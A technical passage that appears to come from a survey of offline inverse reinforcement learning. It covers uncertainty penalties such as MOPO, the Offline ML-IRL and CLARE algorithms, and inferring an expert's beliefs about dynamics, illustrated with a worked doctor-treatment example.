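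Demonstrations from imperfect experts can narrow the set of possible rewards further. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the analyst knows a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keep only the rewards consistent with all these limits. They prove that adding a demonstrator shrinks the set if that demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs nobody else has visited and has a low enough limit. They also prove that the set can approach the one an optimal expert would give, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

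Suppose a second doctor always chooses the risky treatment, and the analyst knows that this lowers patients' expected total reward by at most 1. If the risk is 0.2, the total penalty for harm is at most 11.1, while the first doctor's choices imply that it is at least 5.6. But it is difficult to know the second doctor's limit before knowing the reward. A constant reward also remains in the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations, however many demonstrators there are.

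### What covering the expert's actions guarantees

These results are compatible with Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that transition data need to cover only the state-action pairs that the expert visits. That coverage ensures that their surrogate objective is close to the likelihood. The policy in that likelihood is the one that is best in the learned world model, so the true outcomes of untried actions affect neither the surrogate nor the likelihood.

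For the doctor who always chooses the safe treatment, a world model that correctly predicts recovery after that treatment satisfies the condition perfectly. The likelihood and the surrogate are then identical, whatever risk the model gives for the other treatment. The table shows the cost of harm at which different models predict 97% safe choices, and how an agent with that reward would behave once it learned that the real risk was 0.2:

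| Risk in the world model | Total cost of harm | Safe choices at the real risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 250 | Almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 69% |

All three rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, although one cost is 25 times another. Data that covers the expert's actions is therefore enough to approximate the likelihood, but not to determine how the reward ranks untried actions.

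Zeng and colleagues assume a soft-optimal expert, who would eventually try every action, but this could take a very long time. For example, with a total penalty for harm of 100 and a risk of 0.2, a soft-optimal doctor would use the risky treatment about once in 24 million patients.

Outcomes of actions the expert rejects can therefore be more useful than further demonstrations. If the probability of harm from the risky treatment could be anything up to 1, the doctor's 100 safe choices show only that the total penalty for harm is probably at least 5. Another 100 safe choices would raise this lower limit to 5.8. Outcomes for 200 other patients on the risky treatment, 40 of them harmed, would raise it to about 20, because the probability of harm is then unlikely to exceed 0.26. The penalty would still have no upper limit, because this doctor never chooses the risky treatment.

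## Penalties for uncertain predictions and the algorithms that use them

Analysts often cannot obtain outcomes for the actions an expert rejected, but a world model still predicts them. If the predictions are too favourable, a policy optimised inside the model will exploit them. Offline reinforcement learning usually handles this with pessimism, planning as though uncertain actions were worse than the model predicts. Some methods assume worst-case dynamics, while others subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward. Zeng and colleagues use a penalty in offline IRL, where the reward is unknown, so the penalty affects the inferred reward as well as the policy.

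### From prediction error to a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO* (model-based offline policy optimization), derive a penalty for the case where the reward is known. Let J(π) be a policy's expected total reward under the true dynamics P, and Ĵ(π) the total that the world model P̂ predicts. For each state and action, define

G(s,a) = E_P̂[V(s′)] − E_P[V(s′)]

where V is the policy's true value function. G measures how much the model overrates the next state. The total error is then

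Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ E[ Σ γ^t G(s_t,a_t) ]

where the average runs over trajectories simulated in the model. To prove this, Yu and colleagues follow the model for the first t steps and the true dynamics after that. Moving the switch one step later changes the total by one term of the sum, and adding up all the changes gives the whole gap.

In the treatment example, suppose the model puts the risk of harm at 0.1 when the true risk is 0.2. For the risky treatment, G is −1 − (−2) = 1, and the model overestimates its value by 0.9, predicting −0.9 when the true value is −1.8.

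The analyst cannot calculate G without knowing the true dynamics, but can put a limit on it. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, no value is larger than r_max/(1−γ), and G is at most that number times ‖P̂ − P‖₁. Suppose u(s,a) is at least as large as ‖P̂ − P‖₁ for every state and action. Yu and colleagues define the penalised reward as

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a), with λ = γ r_max/(1−γ)

and prove that a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its true return. An algorithm that maximises the penalised return therefore maximises a lower bound on real performance.

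For the risky treatment, r_max = 1 gives λ = 9. With u = 0.2, the penalty is 1.8, and the treatment's value in the model falls from −0.9 to −2.7. The safe treatment keeps its value of −1, so the planner correctly chooses it. The same penalty can also make the planner too cautious. If the true risk were 0.1 but the analyst could guarantee only that u is at most 0.2, the planner would still reject the risky treatment, even though its true value of −0.9 is better than −1.

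MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published the same year, uses a hard threshold instead. When uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the imagined trajectory ends in a state with a very low value. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

In practice, nobody can check that u is large enough, because that would require the true dynamics. Algorithms instead estimate uncertainty from an ensemble of networks, where network i predicts a mean μ_i and a covariance Σ_i for the next state. MOPO uses the largest predicted covariance:

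u(s,a) = max_i ‖Σ_i(s,a)‖_F

The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. MOReL uses the largest distance between any two predicted means, so its penalty measures disagreement between networks.

Disagreement between models shrinks with more data, but predicted variance need not. If the outcome is 1 for harm and 0 for recovery, and the risk of harm is 0.2, the outcome's standard deviation is 0.4 however many patients the analyst has observed. Risk estimates from models trained on separate samples of 31 patients would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, falling to about 0.03 with 200 patients in each sample. A penalty on predicted variance therefore counts against the risky treatment even if its risk is known exactly. This matters less for simulated robots with deterministic dynamics, where any predicted variance comes from the model's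 own errors.

The original MOPO algorithm uses predicted variance as its measure of uncertainty, although the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as disagreement caused by limited data. Some later versions target uncertainty from limited data, including the version for real robots in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025).

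Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such measures track real prediction errors. They trained policies inside learned models without any penalty, selected the five that exploited the models most, and replayed their imagined steps in the true simulator. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the model's actual error:

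| Uncertainty measure | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks (MOReL) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The ensemble's standard deviation, which combines predicted variance with disagreement, did best. But even a correlation of 0.79 falls well short of the theory's requirement that u never be too small. Lu and colleagues also found that good uncertainty measures can be low far from the training data, because they track the model's error rather than distance from the data.

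Pessimism can also reduce performance. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it.

### The Offline ML-IRL algorithm

Zeng and colleagues' algorithm, Offline ML-IRL, puts the penalty into the inner level of the maximum-likelihood problem. They write it as a number U(s,a), which is zero or negative, and add it to the reward. For example, U can be minus MOPO's measure. For each candidate θ, the policy π_θ maximises the expected value, in the world model, of

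Σ γ^t [ r(s_t,a_t;θ) + U(s_t,a_t) + H(π(·|s_t)) ]

The soft Bellman equations keep their form, with r + U in place of r. The algorithm adapts the loop of the 2022 online version to a fixed world model:

1. Choose initial reward parameters θ₀, an initial policy π₀ and a step size α.
2. Fit the world model P̂ to the transition data.
3. Calculate U from the fitted model.
4. Estimate the soft Q values of the current policy in the world model, using the current reward plus U.
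5. Form a new policy with probabilities proportional to exp Q(s,a).
6. Draw one trajectory from the expert's demonstrations.
7. Simulate one trajectory with the new policy in the world model.
8. Move θ by α times the expert's discounted reward gradients minus the simulated ones, and return to step 4.

The world model and U stay fixed after step 3, so the loop never needs the real environment. U does not depend on θ, so it does not appear in the gradient in step 8. It affects the reward only by changing the policy, and therefore the trajectories the policy generates.

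In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues used a reward network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Between reward updates, they improved the policy by running MOPO for 20 simulated episodes. MOPO used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate Q and another to choose actions.

The penalty weight, λ, is harder to choose in IRL than in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues' formula for λ requires the size of the largest reward, which is not yet known in IRL. Zeng and colleagues took their settings from Lu and colleagues, who had tuned the penalty and the length of imagined trajectories for tasks with known rewards. If the learned reward is on a different scale from those rewards, the same penalty may be much too strong or too weak.

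Kang likens the penalty to conservative Q-learning, which builds pessimism into the value function. Zeng and colleagues, however, make the penalty part of the reward, so planning accounts for it like any other negative reward.

### Convergence of the algorithm

Theorem 2 extends the online algorithm's convergence guarantee to the surrogate objective L̂. It has three conditions:

- Under any policy, the world model can eventually reach every state from every other, without getting stuck in a fixed cycle, and the distribution of states approaches its long-run form at a geometric rate.
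- The gradient of the reward with respect to θ is bounded and changes smoothly with θ.
- The error in the estimated Q values in step 4 is at most ε_app.

If the step size is α₀/√K in a run of K rounds, then

average of max |log π_{k+1}(a|s) − log π_{θ_k}(a|s)| = O(K^(−1/2)) + O(ε_app)

average of ‖∇L̂(θ_k)‖² = O(K^(−1/2)) + O(ε_app)

The averages are over rounds and random trajectories, and O(x) means at most a constant times x. The first line means that the current policy stays close to the best policy for the current reward, and the second means that the gradient of L̂ becomes small.

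To prove the first line, Zeng and colleagues track e_k, the largest difference between the Q values of the current policy and those of the best policy for the current reward. They show that

e_k ≤ γe_{k−1} + 4αL_q² + 2γε_app/(1−γ)

where L_q is the largest possible reward gradient divided by 1 − γ. The first two terms work as in the online algorithm, and the third comes from errors in estimating Q. For the second line, they show that each reward update raises L̂ by about α times the squared gradient, apart from small errors. Because L̂ has an upper limit, it cannot keep rising by large amounts, so the gradients must be small on average.

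More rounds do not remove the ε_app term, which can be large. The bound on the policy's error contains (2 + 4γ/(1−γ)²)ε_app, or 362ε_app when γ = 0.9. In the worst case, an error of 0.01 in Q could leave an average error of 3.6 in a log-probability, a factor of about 37 in the probability.

Theorem 3 shows that any flat point is a global maximum if the reward is linear, r(s,a;θ) = θ · φ(s,a), with fixed features φ. Define

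F(θ,π) = E_expert[ Σ γ^t (r + U) ] − E_{π,P̂}[ Σ γ^t (r + U + H) ]

so that L̂(θ) is the minimum of F over all policies. Suppose the gradient of L̂ is zero at θ̃, and let π̃ be the best policy for that reward. The expert's and π̃'s discounted feature totals are then equal. With π̃ held fixed, F is a linear function of θ whose slope is the difference between these totals, so it is constant. For any other θ,

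L̂(θ) ≤ F(θ,π̃) = F(θ̃,π̃) = L̂(θ̃)

and θ̃ is a global maximum. Zeng and colleagues present this as a saddle-point argument and describe the problem as not concave. In fact, L̂ is a minimum of linear functions of θ (plus constants), which makes it concave and leads to the same conclusion.

If the transition data also meet the requirement of Theorem 1, the likelihood at θ̃ is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem requires a flat point to exist, so it does not apply to the doctor who always chooses the safe treatment.

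The best likelihood in Theorem 3 is also the highest that an agent planning with the penalty can reach, so the reward that achieves it can differ from the expert's.

### What the penalty does to the inferred reward

Suppose the analyst knows that the risk of harm is 0.2 but still applies a penalty of 1 to the risky treatment. Let C be the total cost of harm. The log-odds of the safe treatment are now

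−1 + 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × C

The cost of harm, C, must be 4.4 instead of 10 to match the doctor's log-odds of 0.8, because the penalty already accounts for part of the doctor's caution. The true cost of 10 would predict 86% safe choices and fit the record worse.

| Penalty on the risky treatment | Inferred cost of harm | Safe choices with the penalty | Safe choices without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 69% | 69% |
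| 0.5 | 7.2 | 69% | 57% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 69% | 45% |
| 1.8 | 0 | 69% | 27% |

All four results fit the doctor's choices perfectly when the policy uses the same penalty. With a penalty of 1.8, the doctor appears not to care about harm. The penalty describes the analyst's uncertainty about a drug with few records, but the algorithm fits the reward as though the penalty had influenced the doctor. The doctor may know the drug well and have no such reason to avoid it.

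This distortion shrinks with more data if the penalty measures disagreement between models. Suppose the estimated risk is 0.2, and the penalty equals the value that would be lost if the true risk were one standard error higher. With 31 patients on the risky treatment, the penalty is 0.65 and the inferred weight on avoiding harm is 6.4. With 200 patients the inferred weight is 8.6, and with 2,000 it is 9.6. A penalty based on predicted variance would not shrink this way, because patients' outcomes remain random.

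Sometimes the penalty improves the recovered reward. In the earlier maze example, a gap that existed only in the model made the expert's detour look like a preference. If the ensemble is uncertain about the gap, a penalty for going through it explains the detour, so the algorithm no longer has to give the squares beyond the gap a low reward.

When the model is wrong about an action that the expert sometimes takes, the inferred cost depends on the objective. With a modelled risk of 0.1 and a true risk of 0.2, maximising the likelihood L without a penalty gives a cost of 20. A penalty of 1 lowers this to 8.9, which happens to be close to the true cost. But Offline ML-IRL maximises the surrogate L̂, for which the same penalty lowers the inferred cost from 5.7 to −5.4, so harm appears desirable.

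As before, the policy must choose the risky treatment 62% of the time in this model to match the harms in the doctor's record. The penalty discourages that treatment, so the reward has to compensate by favoring harm.

### CLARE: conservatism inside the reward

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE* (conservative model-based reward learning), make the reward itself conservative instead of adding a separate penalty. Their method uses expert data and a second, "diverse" dataset from less skilled behaviour. It alternates between improving a policy in the world model and changing the reward r to reduce the loss

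Z·E_model[r] − E_expert[r] − E_all[βr] + Z·ψ(r)

E_model is the average over state-action pairs that the current policy visits in the world model, E_expert is the average over the expert data, and E_all is the average over both datasets together. The weight β(s,a) determines how much to favour each recorded pair, and Z = 1 + E_all[β]. Yue and colleagues use r² for the function ψ, which keeps the reward from growing without limit.

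Reducing the loss raises the reward where the expert went and on pairs with positive weights, and lowers it where the policy goes in the model. If every β is zero, the method becomes ordinary maximum-entropy IRL inside the world model. In general, Yue and colleagues prove that the policy aims for the visitation frequencies

(d_expert + βd_all)/Z

where d_expert and d_all are the frequencies in the expert data and in the combined data. The weights thus change which behaviour the reward has to explain.

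To choose the weights, they bound how much worse the learned policy π performs than the expert, π_E. Let J now be the average reward per step, weighted by visitation frequencies, and suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let TV be half the sum of absolute differences between two distributions. Then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) · E_model[TV(P,P̂)] + 2TV(d_model, d_expert) + 2TV(d_expert, d_true)

where d_model is the policy's visitation frequencies in the world model and d_true is the expert's real ones. The terms measure the model's error where the policy goes, the policy's departure from the expert data, and the error from having limited expert data.

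Moving the policy away from an inaccurately modelled state-action pair reduces the first term of the bound but can increase the second. Let c(s,a) be 2γ/(1−γ) times the model's error at a pair. Shifting a small share of visits from a pair in the expert data to the most accurately modelled pair raises the second term by at most twice that share, so the shift lowers the bound if c at the original pair exceeds its minimum by more than 2. The target that minimizes the bound therefore drops such pairs, even if the expert visited them, and gives their share to the most accurately modelled pairs.

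With γ = 0.9 and a perfectly modelled safe treatment, the cut-off is a total variation (TV) error of 0.11. If the model puts the risk at 0.05 when it is really 0.2, the error is 0.15, which is above the cut-off, so the target contains no risky treatments. The reward would then have to fit a doctor who never takes the risk, although the real doctor takes it 31% of the time.

The true model error is unknown, so the practical version uses MOPO's predicted variance and a threshold chosen by the user. Let D be the total number of recorded pairs and D_E the number from the expert. Let N′ be the number of all pairs below or at the threshold, and N″ the number of expert pairs above it. The weights are:

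- N″D/(N′D_E) for every pair at or below the threshold;
- −D/D_E for expert pairs above it;
- zero for all other pairs.

This removes the uncertain expert pairs from the target and spreads their share evenly over all the reliable pairs, whoever produced them.

Zeng and colleagues object that CLARE makes the policy match the mixture of all the data, so when expert demonstrations are scarce and most of the other data come from a poor policy, the recovered reward explains the poor policy's behaviour. Offline ML-IRL uses the other data only to fit the world model and calculate the penalty.

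The weighting rule shows when this objection applies. With 1,000 expert pairs and 9,000 others, of which 7,200 are reliable, the other data make up 18% of the target if 200 expert pairs are uncertain and 78% if 800 are. If no expert pairs are uncertain, all the weights are zero and the target is the expert data alone. Performance improved as Yue and colleagues lowered the threshold, but their test used only expert data, so there was no poorer behaviour to imitate.

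Zeng and colleagues also argue that matching visitation frequencies in an inaccurate model cannot guarantee a good reward. Their own surrogate has a similar weakness, because at its maximum the expert's real visits and the policy's simulated visits have the same discounted reward gradients. This is why an underestimated risk made harm look desirable in the treatment example.

### Using the reward with or without the penalty

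To reproduce the expert's behaviour in the original world model, the policy should keep the original penalty, because the algorithm fitted the reward to work with it. A new dataset requires a new world model and therefore a new penalty. Zeng and colleagues tested this kind of reward transfer on simulated robots. They inferred a reward using a transition dataset that included expert-level behaviour, then used it to label transitions recorded while another policy was still learning. Running MOPO on the labelled data gave similar results to running Offline ML-IRL directly on that dataset. The policy still planned with a penalty, so the test doesn't show how well the reward would work without one.

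The penalty guards against model errors, which don't arise in the real environment or an accurate simulator. But dropping it there also removes the caution that it accounted for. With the inferred cost of 4.4, the predicted share of safe choices falls to 45%, and 11% of patients are harmed instead of 6%. If the risk rises to 0.5, the true reward gives 97% safe choices, while the inferred reward gives 88% with the old penalty and 73% without it. Keeping the penalty works better here, but it would also make the policy avoid a drug because the original dataset had few records of it, even if later trials had established its risk.

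CLARE builds its conservatism into the reward, so the user cannot remove it afterwards. Yue and colleagues used a learned reward to train a policy in the true simulator and found that training was more stable than with the true reward, which they attribute to this conservatism. That is an advantage for someone who only wants a reliable policy, but it makes the reward harder to interpret, because a low value may mean that the expert avoided something or that the data about it were poor.

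An analyst who wants to know how bad the doctor thinks harm is should therefore repeat the inference with several penalty weights, including zero. If the estimates range from 4.4 to 10, much of the result depends on the choice of penalty, and more outcome data on the risky treatment would be worth collecting. The model of the doctor should include a penalty only if the doctor was also uncertain about the drug and avoided it partly for that reason.

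## Inferring what the expert believes about the environment

The doctor's choices depend on how the doctor thinks the environment works, which may differ from both the real environment and the analyst's world model. An expert's beliefs about the dynamics are called the subjective dynamics.

Suppose the risky treatment harms 20% of patients, but the doctor believes that it harms 10%. The doctor's total cost of harm, C, is still 10. The log-odds of the safe treatment are now

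−1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

so the doctor chooses it 47.5% of the time instead of 69%. An analyst who has a perfect world model and assumes that the doctor knows the true risk will solve −1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × C = −0.1 and infer a cost of 5. The doctor underestimates the danger, but seems to care less about harm. If the doctor instead believed that the risk was 0.4, the same analyst would infer a cost of 20.

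More transition data cannot correct this error, because the world model is already right. A world model built with the doctor's mistaken estimate of the risk would give the right cost. The analyst needs the doctor's estimate to infer the reward, but the true risk to decide how to treat patients. An automated system that combined the true risk with a cost of 5 would repeat the doctor's mistake and harm 10.5% of patients. With the doctor's real cost of 10, it would harm 6%.

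### Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from rewards

Wei, Zeng and colleagues prove in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any beliefs can explain soft-optimal behaviour if the reward is free to adjust. Let r be the expert's reward, P the subjective dynamics and V the resulting soft values. For any other dynamics P′, define

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) − γ Σ V(s′) ( P′(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) )

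Adding the discounted future value under P′ to r′ gives the original Q(s,a), so the values and the policy stay the same.

For example, a doctor who knows that the risk is 0.2 and has a cost of harm of 10 would also choose the safe treatment 47.5% of the time if prescribing the risky drug had an extra reward of 0.9. The table compares three explanations of the same record:

| Explanation | Safe choices now | After learning that the risk is 0.2 | After learning that the risk has risen to 0.5 |
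|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the risk is 0.1, cost of harm 10 | 47.5% | 69% | 97% |
| Knows the risk is 0.2, cost of harm 5 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 78% |
| Knows the risk is 0.2, cost of harm 10, likes prescribing the risky drug | 47.5% | 47.5% | 93% |

We cannot distinguish these explanations with more records of the same kind, but we might with records from before and after the publication of a large drug trial, if the doctor read the results.

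Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem by counting unknowns. With ten states and two actions, the choice probabilities provide ten independent numbers, while the expert's beliefs alone consist of 200 transition probabilities. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, that is, that people's beliefs equal the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Offline ML-IRL makes a similar assumption by modeling the expert as planning in the analyst's world model.

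### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to estimate the reward, the expert's beliefs and the true dynamics from the same demonstrations. They maximise

Σ [ log π(a_t|s_t) + log P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) ]

where the policy π depends on the reward and the beliefs, and P is the true dynamics. Write P_E for the expert's beliefs. For any parameter θ_i of the reward or the beliefs, the derivative of Q satisfies

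∂Q(s,a)/∂θ_i = ∂r(s,a)/∂θ_i + γ Σ V(s′) ∂P_E(s′|s,a)/∂θ_i + γ Σ P_E(s′|s,a) E_π[ ∂Q(s′,a′)/∂θ_i ]

The first term is the change in the immediate reward, the second is the change in what the expert expects to happen next, and the third carries the effects of later steps back to the present. Herman and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this equation converges to a single solution.

This general form does not link the expert's beliefs to the true dynamics, so the ambiguity remains. In their experiments, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the expert knew the true dynamics. Under this assumption, the expert's choices provide evidence about both the environment and the reward. An action the expert avoids probably leads somewhere bad, even if the data contain few examples of its outcome.

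An expert's choices can be strong evidence about the environment. Suppose the original doctor knows that the risk is 0.2, and the analyst knows that the penalty for harm is 10. The analyst can then estimate the risk from 100 choices with a standard error of 0.024, compared with 0.072 from the outcomes of the 31 patients who received the risky treatment. But if the penalty is unknown, the choices add nothing, because for any risk there is some penalty that fits them.

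The test environment was a grid based on a satellite image, where moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. The reward had only two weights, and each type of terrain had the same dynamics everywhere. The same few parameters therefore had to fit choices in many places, which made it harder to offset errors in the dynamics by adjusting the reward. Joint estimation needed far fewer demonstrations than maximum causal entropy IRL with dynamics estimated from the transitions alone, and it predicted behaviour better on a second map. The simulated expert knew the true dynamics, so these results do not show how the method handles an expert who is mistaken about them.

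### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, allow the expert to be wrong about the environment, but they also need to observe the expert doing tasks with known rewards. They infer the expert's beliefs from these tasks, then use those beliefs to infer the reward in a new task.

Each training task i has its own Q function, but all the tasks share one model T of the person's beliefs. The algorithm minimises

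−Σ log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s,a)²

δ_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − E_T[ r_i(s,a,s′) + γV_i(s′) ]

The first sum measures how poorly the Q functions predict the person's actions. The second penalises Q functions that are inconsistent with the known rewards and the candidate beliefs, and ρ sets the strength of this penalty.

In the treatment example, the doctor could play a simulation with the same drugs, in which the penalty for harm is 20 points and everything else is scored as before. A doctor who believes the risk is 0.1 would have log-odds of −1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.8 for the safe treatment and choose it 69% of the time. Because the analyst knows the penalty in the simulation, they can solve for the believed risk of 0.1, then use it to recover the penalty of 10 from the real record. This works only if the doctor has the same beliefs, and is equally consistent, in the simulation and in the clinic.

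One task may not be enough, even with a known reward. Reddy and colleagues point out that a model in which every action leads to the best possible next state could explain the person's behaviour in a single task. Adding tasks with different goals rules this out. They also try restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some action can really produce:

T(s′|s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,b) f(b|s,a)

Here f(b|s,a) is the probability that a person who takes action a expects the effect of action b, for example because they confuse two controls. In simulations, more tasks made the inferred beliefs more accurate, and the restriction helped when the beliefs were close to the truth.

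In another simulation, the user had mistaken beliefs about how to move around a grid. IRL recovered the user's reward when it used the learned beliefs, but not when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct. A version of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which players use thrusters to land a spacecraft. Each of nine landing sites was a separate task. The players' actions made more sense in a slower version of the game than in the real one. The researchers then added an assistant that replaced each input with the one whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out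 their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is only indirect evidence about what the players believed. The assistant also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which could have made the game easier whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues add that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the full calculation is too hard.

### A prior on the expert's accuracy

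Wei and colleagues do not require tasks with known rewards. They use a prior that says how accurate the expert's beliefs are likely to be. Let θ₁ be the parameters of the reward, θ₂ those of the subjective dynamics P̂, and θ both together. The posterior probability is

Pr(θ|data) ∝ Pr(θ) · Π π(a_t|s_t;θ)

and the prior is

Pr(θ) ∝ exp( λ Σ log P̂(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t;θ₂) )

The prior gives more weight to beliefs that make the recorded transitions likely. A larger λ means the analyst is more confident that the expert knows the environment. Unlike most priors, this one depends on the data, as though the expert had already learned from λ copies of the transition record.

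The method looks for the most probable θ, which maximises the average over the data of

log π(a|s;θ) + λ log P̂(s′|s,a;θ₂)

With λ = 1, this is the objective that Herman and colleagues used in their experiments. The gradient of the first term is

∇log π(a|s;θ) = ∇Q(s,a) − E_{b∼π}[ ∇Q(s,b) ]

The gradient of Q(s,a) with respect to the reward parameters is the same discounted sum of reward gradients as in ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL, except that the trajectories follow the believed dynamics. The gradient with respect to the belief parameters θ₂ is the expected discounted sum of γ Σ V(s′) ∇P̂(s′|s,a;θ₂) along trajectories that start with action a in state s and then follow the believed dynamics.

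An update can therefore make a recorded action more likely either by raising the rewards that follow it or by making the expert's estimated beliefs about its outcome more optimistic. Without the prior, the algorithm has no basis for choosing between these explanations.

In the earlier example, the doctor believes that the risk is 0.1, but the risk in the data is 0.2. If the cost of harm is unknown, any positive λ gives an estimated belief of 0.2 and an estimated cost of 5. For every believed risk, there is a cost that fits the doctor's choices perfectly, so the estimated risk depends only on the prior, which assumes that the doctor's belief matches the data.

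The size of λ matters if the analyst already knows that the cost is 10. The doctor's choices then point to a risk of 0.1, while the prior favours 0.2. The estimated risk is 0.10 when λ is 0.001, 0.11 when λ is 0.5, and 0.17 when λ is 10.

### Worst-case dynamics outside the data

With a large λ, the method also becomes cautious about actions missing from the data. To show this, Wei and colleagues use Zeng and colleagues' split of the likelihood into the surrogate, E_expert[ Σ γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ] − E[V(s_0)], and a remainder that comes from errors in the dynamics where the expert goes. Let ε be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the believed and true dynamics over the expert's visits, and let R_max be the largest size of any reward plus the log of the number of actions. Pinsker's inequality limits the total difference in probabilities to the square root of twice the divergence, so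 the remainder is at most

γR_max/(1−γ)² · √(2ε)

With enough data, a large λ keeps ε small and makes the remainder negligible. The first term of the surrogate uses the expert's recorded trajectories, so only the second term, −E[V(s_0)], depends on the believed dynamics. Maximising the likelihood therefore selects dynamics that make the best achievable value as low as possible. The prior prevents this where there are data. Elsewhere, the policy is optimised for the worst case, so the method needs no separate uncertainty penalty.

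For the doctor who always chooses the safe treatment, with no data on the risky one, this pushes the believed risk to 1. A penalty of 5 is then enough to predict 97% safe choices, whereas with a believed risk of 0.2 the penalty would have to be 25. The inferred belief reflects a lack of data rather than anything known about the doctor, although avoiding an untested drug is sensible. If an agent with a penalty of 5 later learned that the risk was 0.2, it would choose the safe treatment only 47.5% of the time.

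Wei and colleagues also bound the difference in performance between the learned policy π̂ and the expert's policy π_E in the real environment:

|J(π̂) − J(π_E)| ≤ ε_π/(1−γ) + γ(κ+1)R_max/(1−γ)² · √(2ε)

J is the expected total of reward plus entropy, ε_π is the average of −log π̂(a|s) over the state-action pairs the expert visits, and κ is the largest ratio of the learned policy's visitation frequency to the expert's. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor on the policy error by 10 and the factor on the dynamics error by 110, so accurate dynamics matter most when the policy plans far ahead.

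The bound is very loose. Even for a perfect copy of the doctor who chooses the safe treatment 69% of the time, the first term is 0.62, because ε_π includes the doctor's own randomness. Modelling the risk as 0.1 instead of 0.2 adds at least 16 to the bound, although the expected rewards of the two treatments differ by only 0.8. J is also computed from the inferred reward, so the bound does not show whether that reward is correct. If the expert is mistaken about the environment, inferring their beliefs accurately makes ε larger and the guarantee weaker.

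### The gridworld test

Wei and colleagues examined the effect of λ in a 5 × 5 grid, where an expert travelled from the bottom left corner to the top right. The data were 100 trajectories of 50 steps. They wrote the reward of each square as the log of a "target probability", which was 1 for the goal. For comparison, they also trained a two-stage method that fitted the dynamics first and then held them fixed. The last column adds up the figures for the goal and the two squares next to it:

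| Method | Target probability of the goal | Goal and adjacent squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

With λ = 0.001, the learned dynamics allowed diagonal moves, which were impossible in the real grid. These moves tended to point towards the goal, so the model explained the expert's actions partly by making them more effective than they were. The reward spread to squares far from the goal. The two-stage method also produced impossible moves, but in more random directions. Raising λ to 0.5 greatly reduced the problem, and raising it to 10 changed the reward little more.

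The test shows that assuming an accurate expert helps when the expert is accurate. In their simulated-robot tests, Wei and colleagues weighted the accuracy term 100 times as heavily as the expert's choices, and their algorithms outperformed other offline methods in most settings. They leave inferring rewards and beliefs from biased people to future work.

### Evidence about beliefs

Observing several tasks helps only if the analyst knows something about their rewards. Otherwise, the analyst can use the formula for r′ to adjust each task's reward separately to fit any shared beliefs. For example, if the doctor uses the same risky drug for two diseases, and the penalty for harm differs between them, the analyst can infer the ratio of the two penalties from the doctor's choices, but not the believed risk. If the analyst also knows one of the penalties, they can work out the other penalty and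 the believed risk.

Games and sports often have known rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. The researchers assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, and restricted the form of the beliefs. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), researchers have also used tasks with known rewards to estimate how consistent people are, which other methods often have to assume.

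The analyst could also ask the doctor directly. An answer of 10% would give the correct penalty for harm, but an answer of 5% would give a penalty of 20, and an answer of 20% would give a penalty of 5. Small errors in a stated probability therefore matter a lot when the probability is low. The doctor may also act on a different belief from the one they state.

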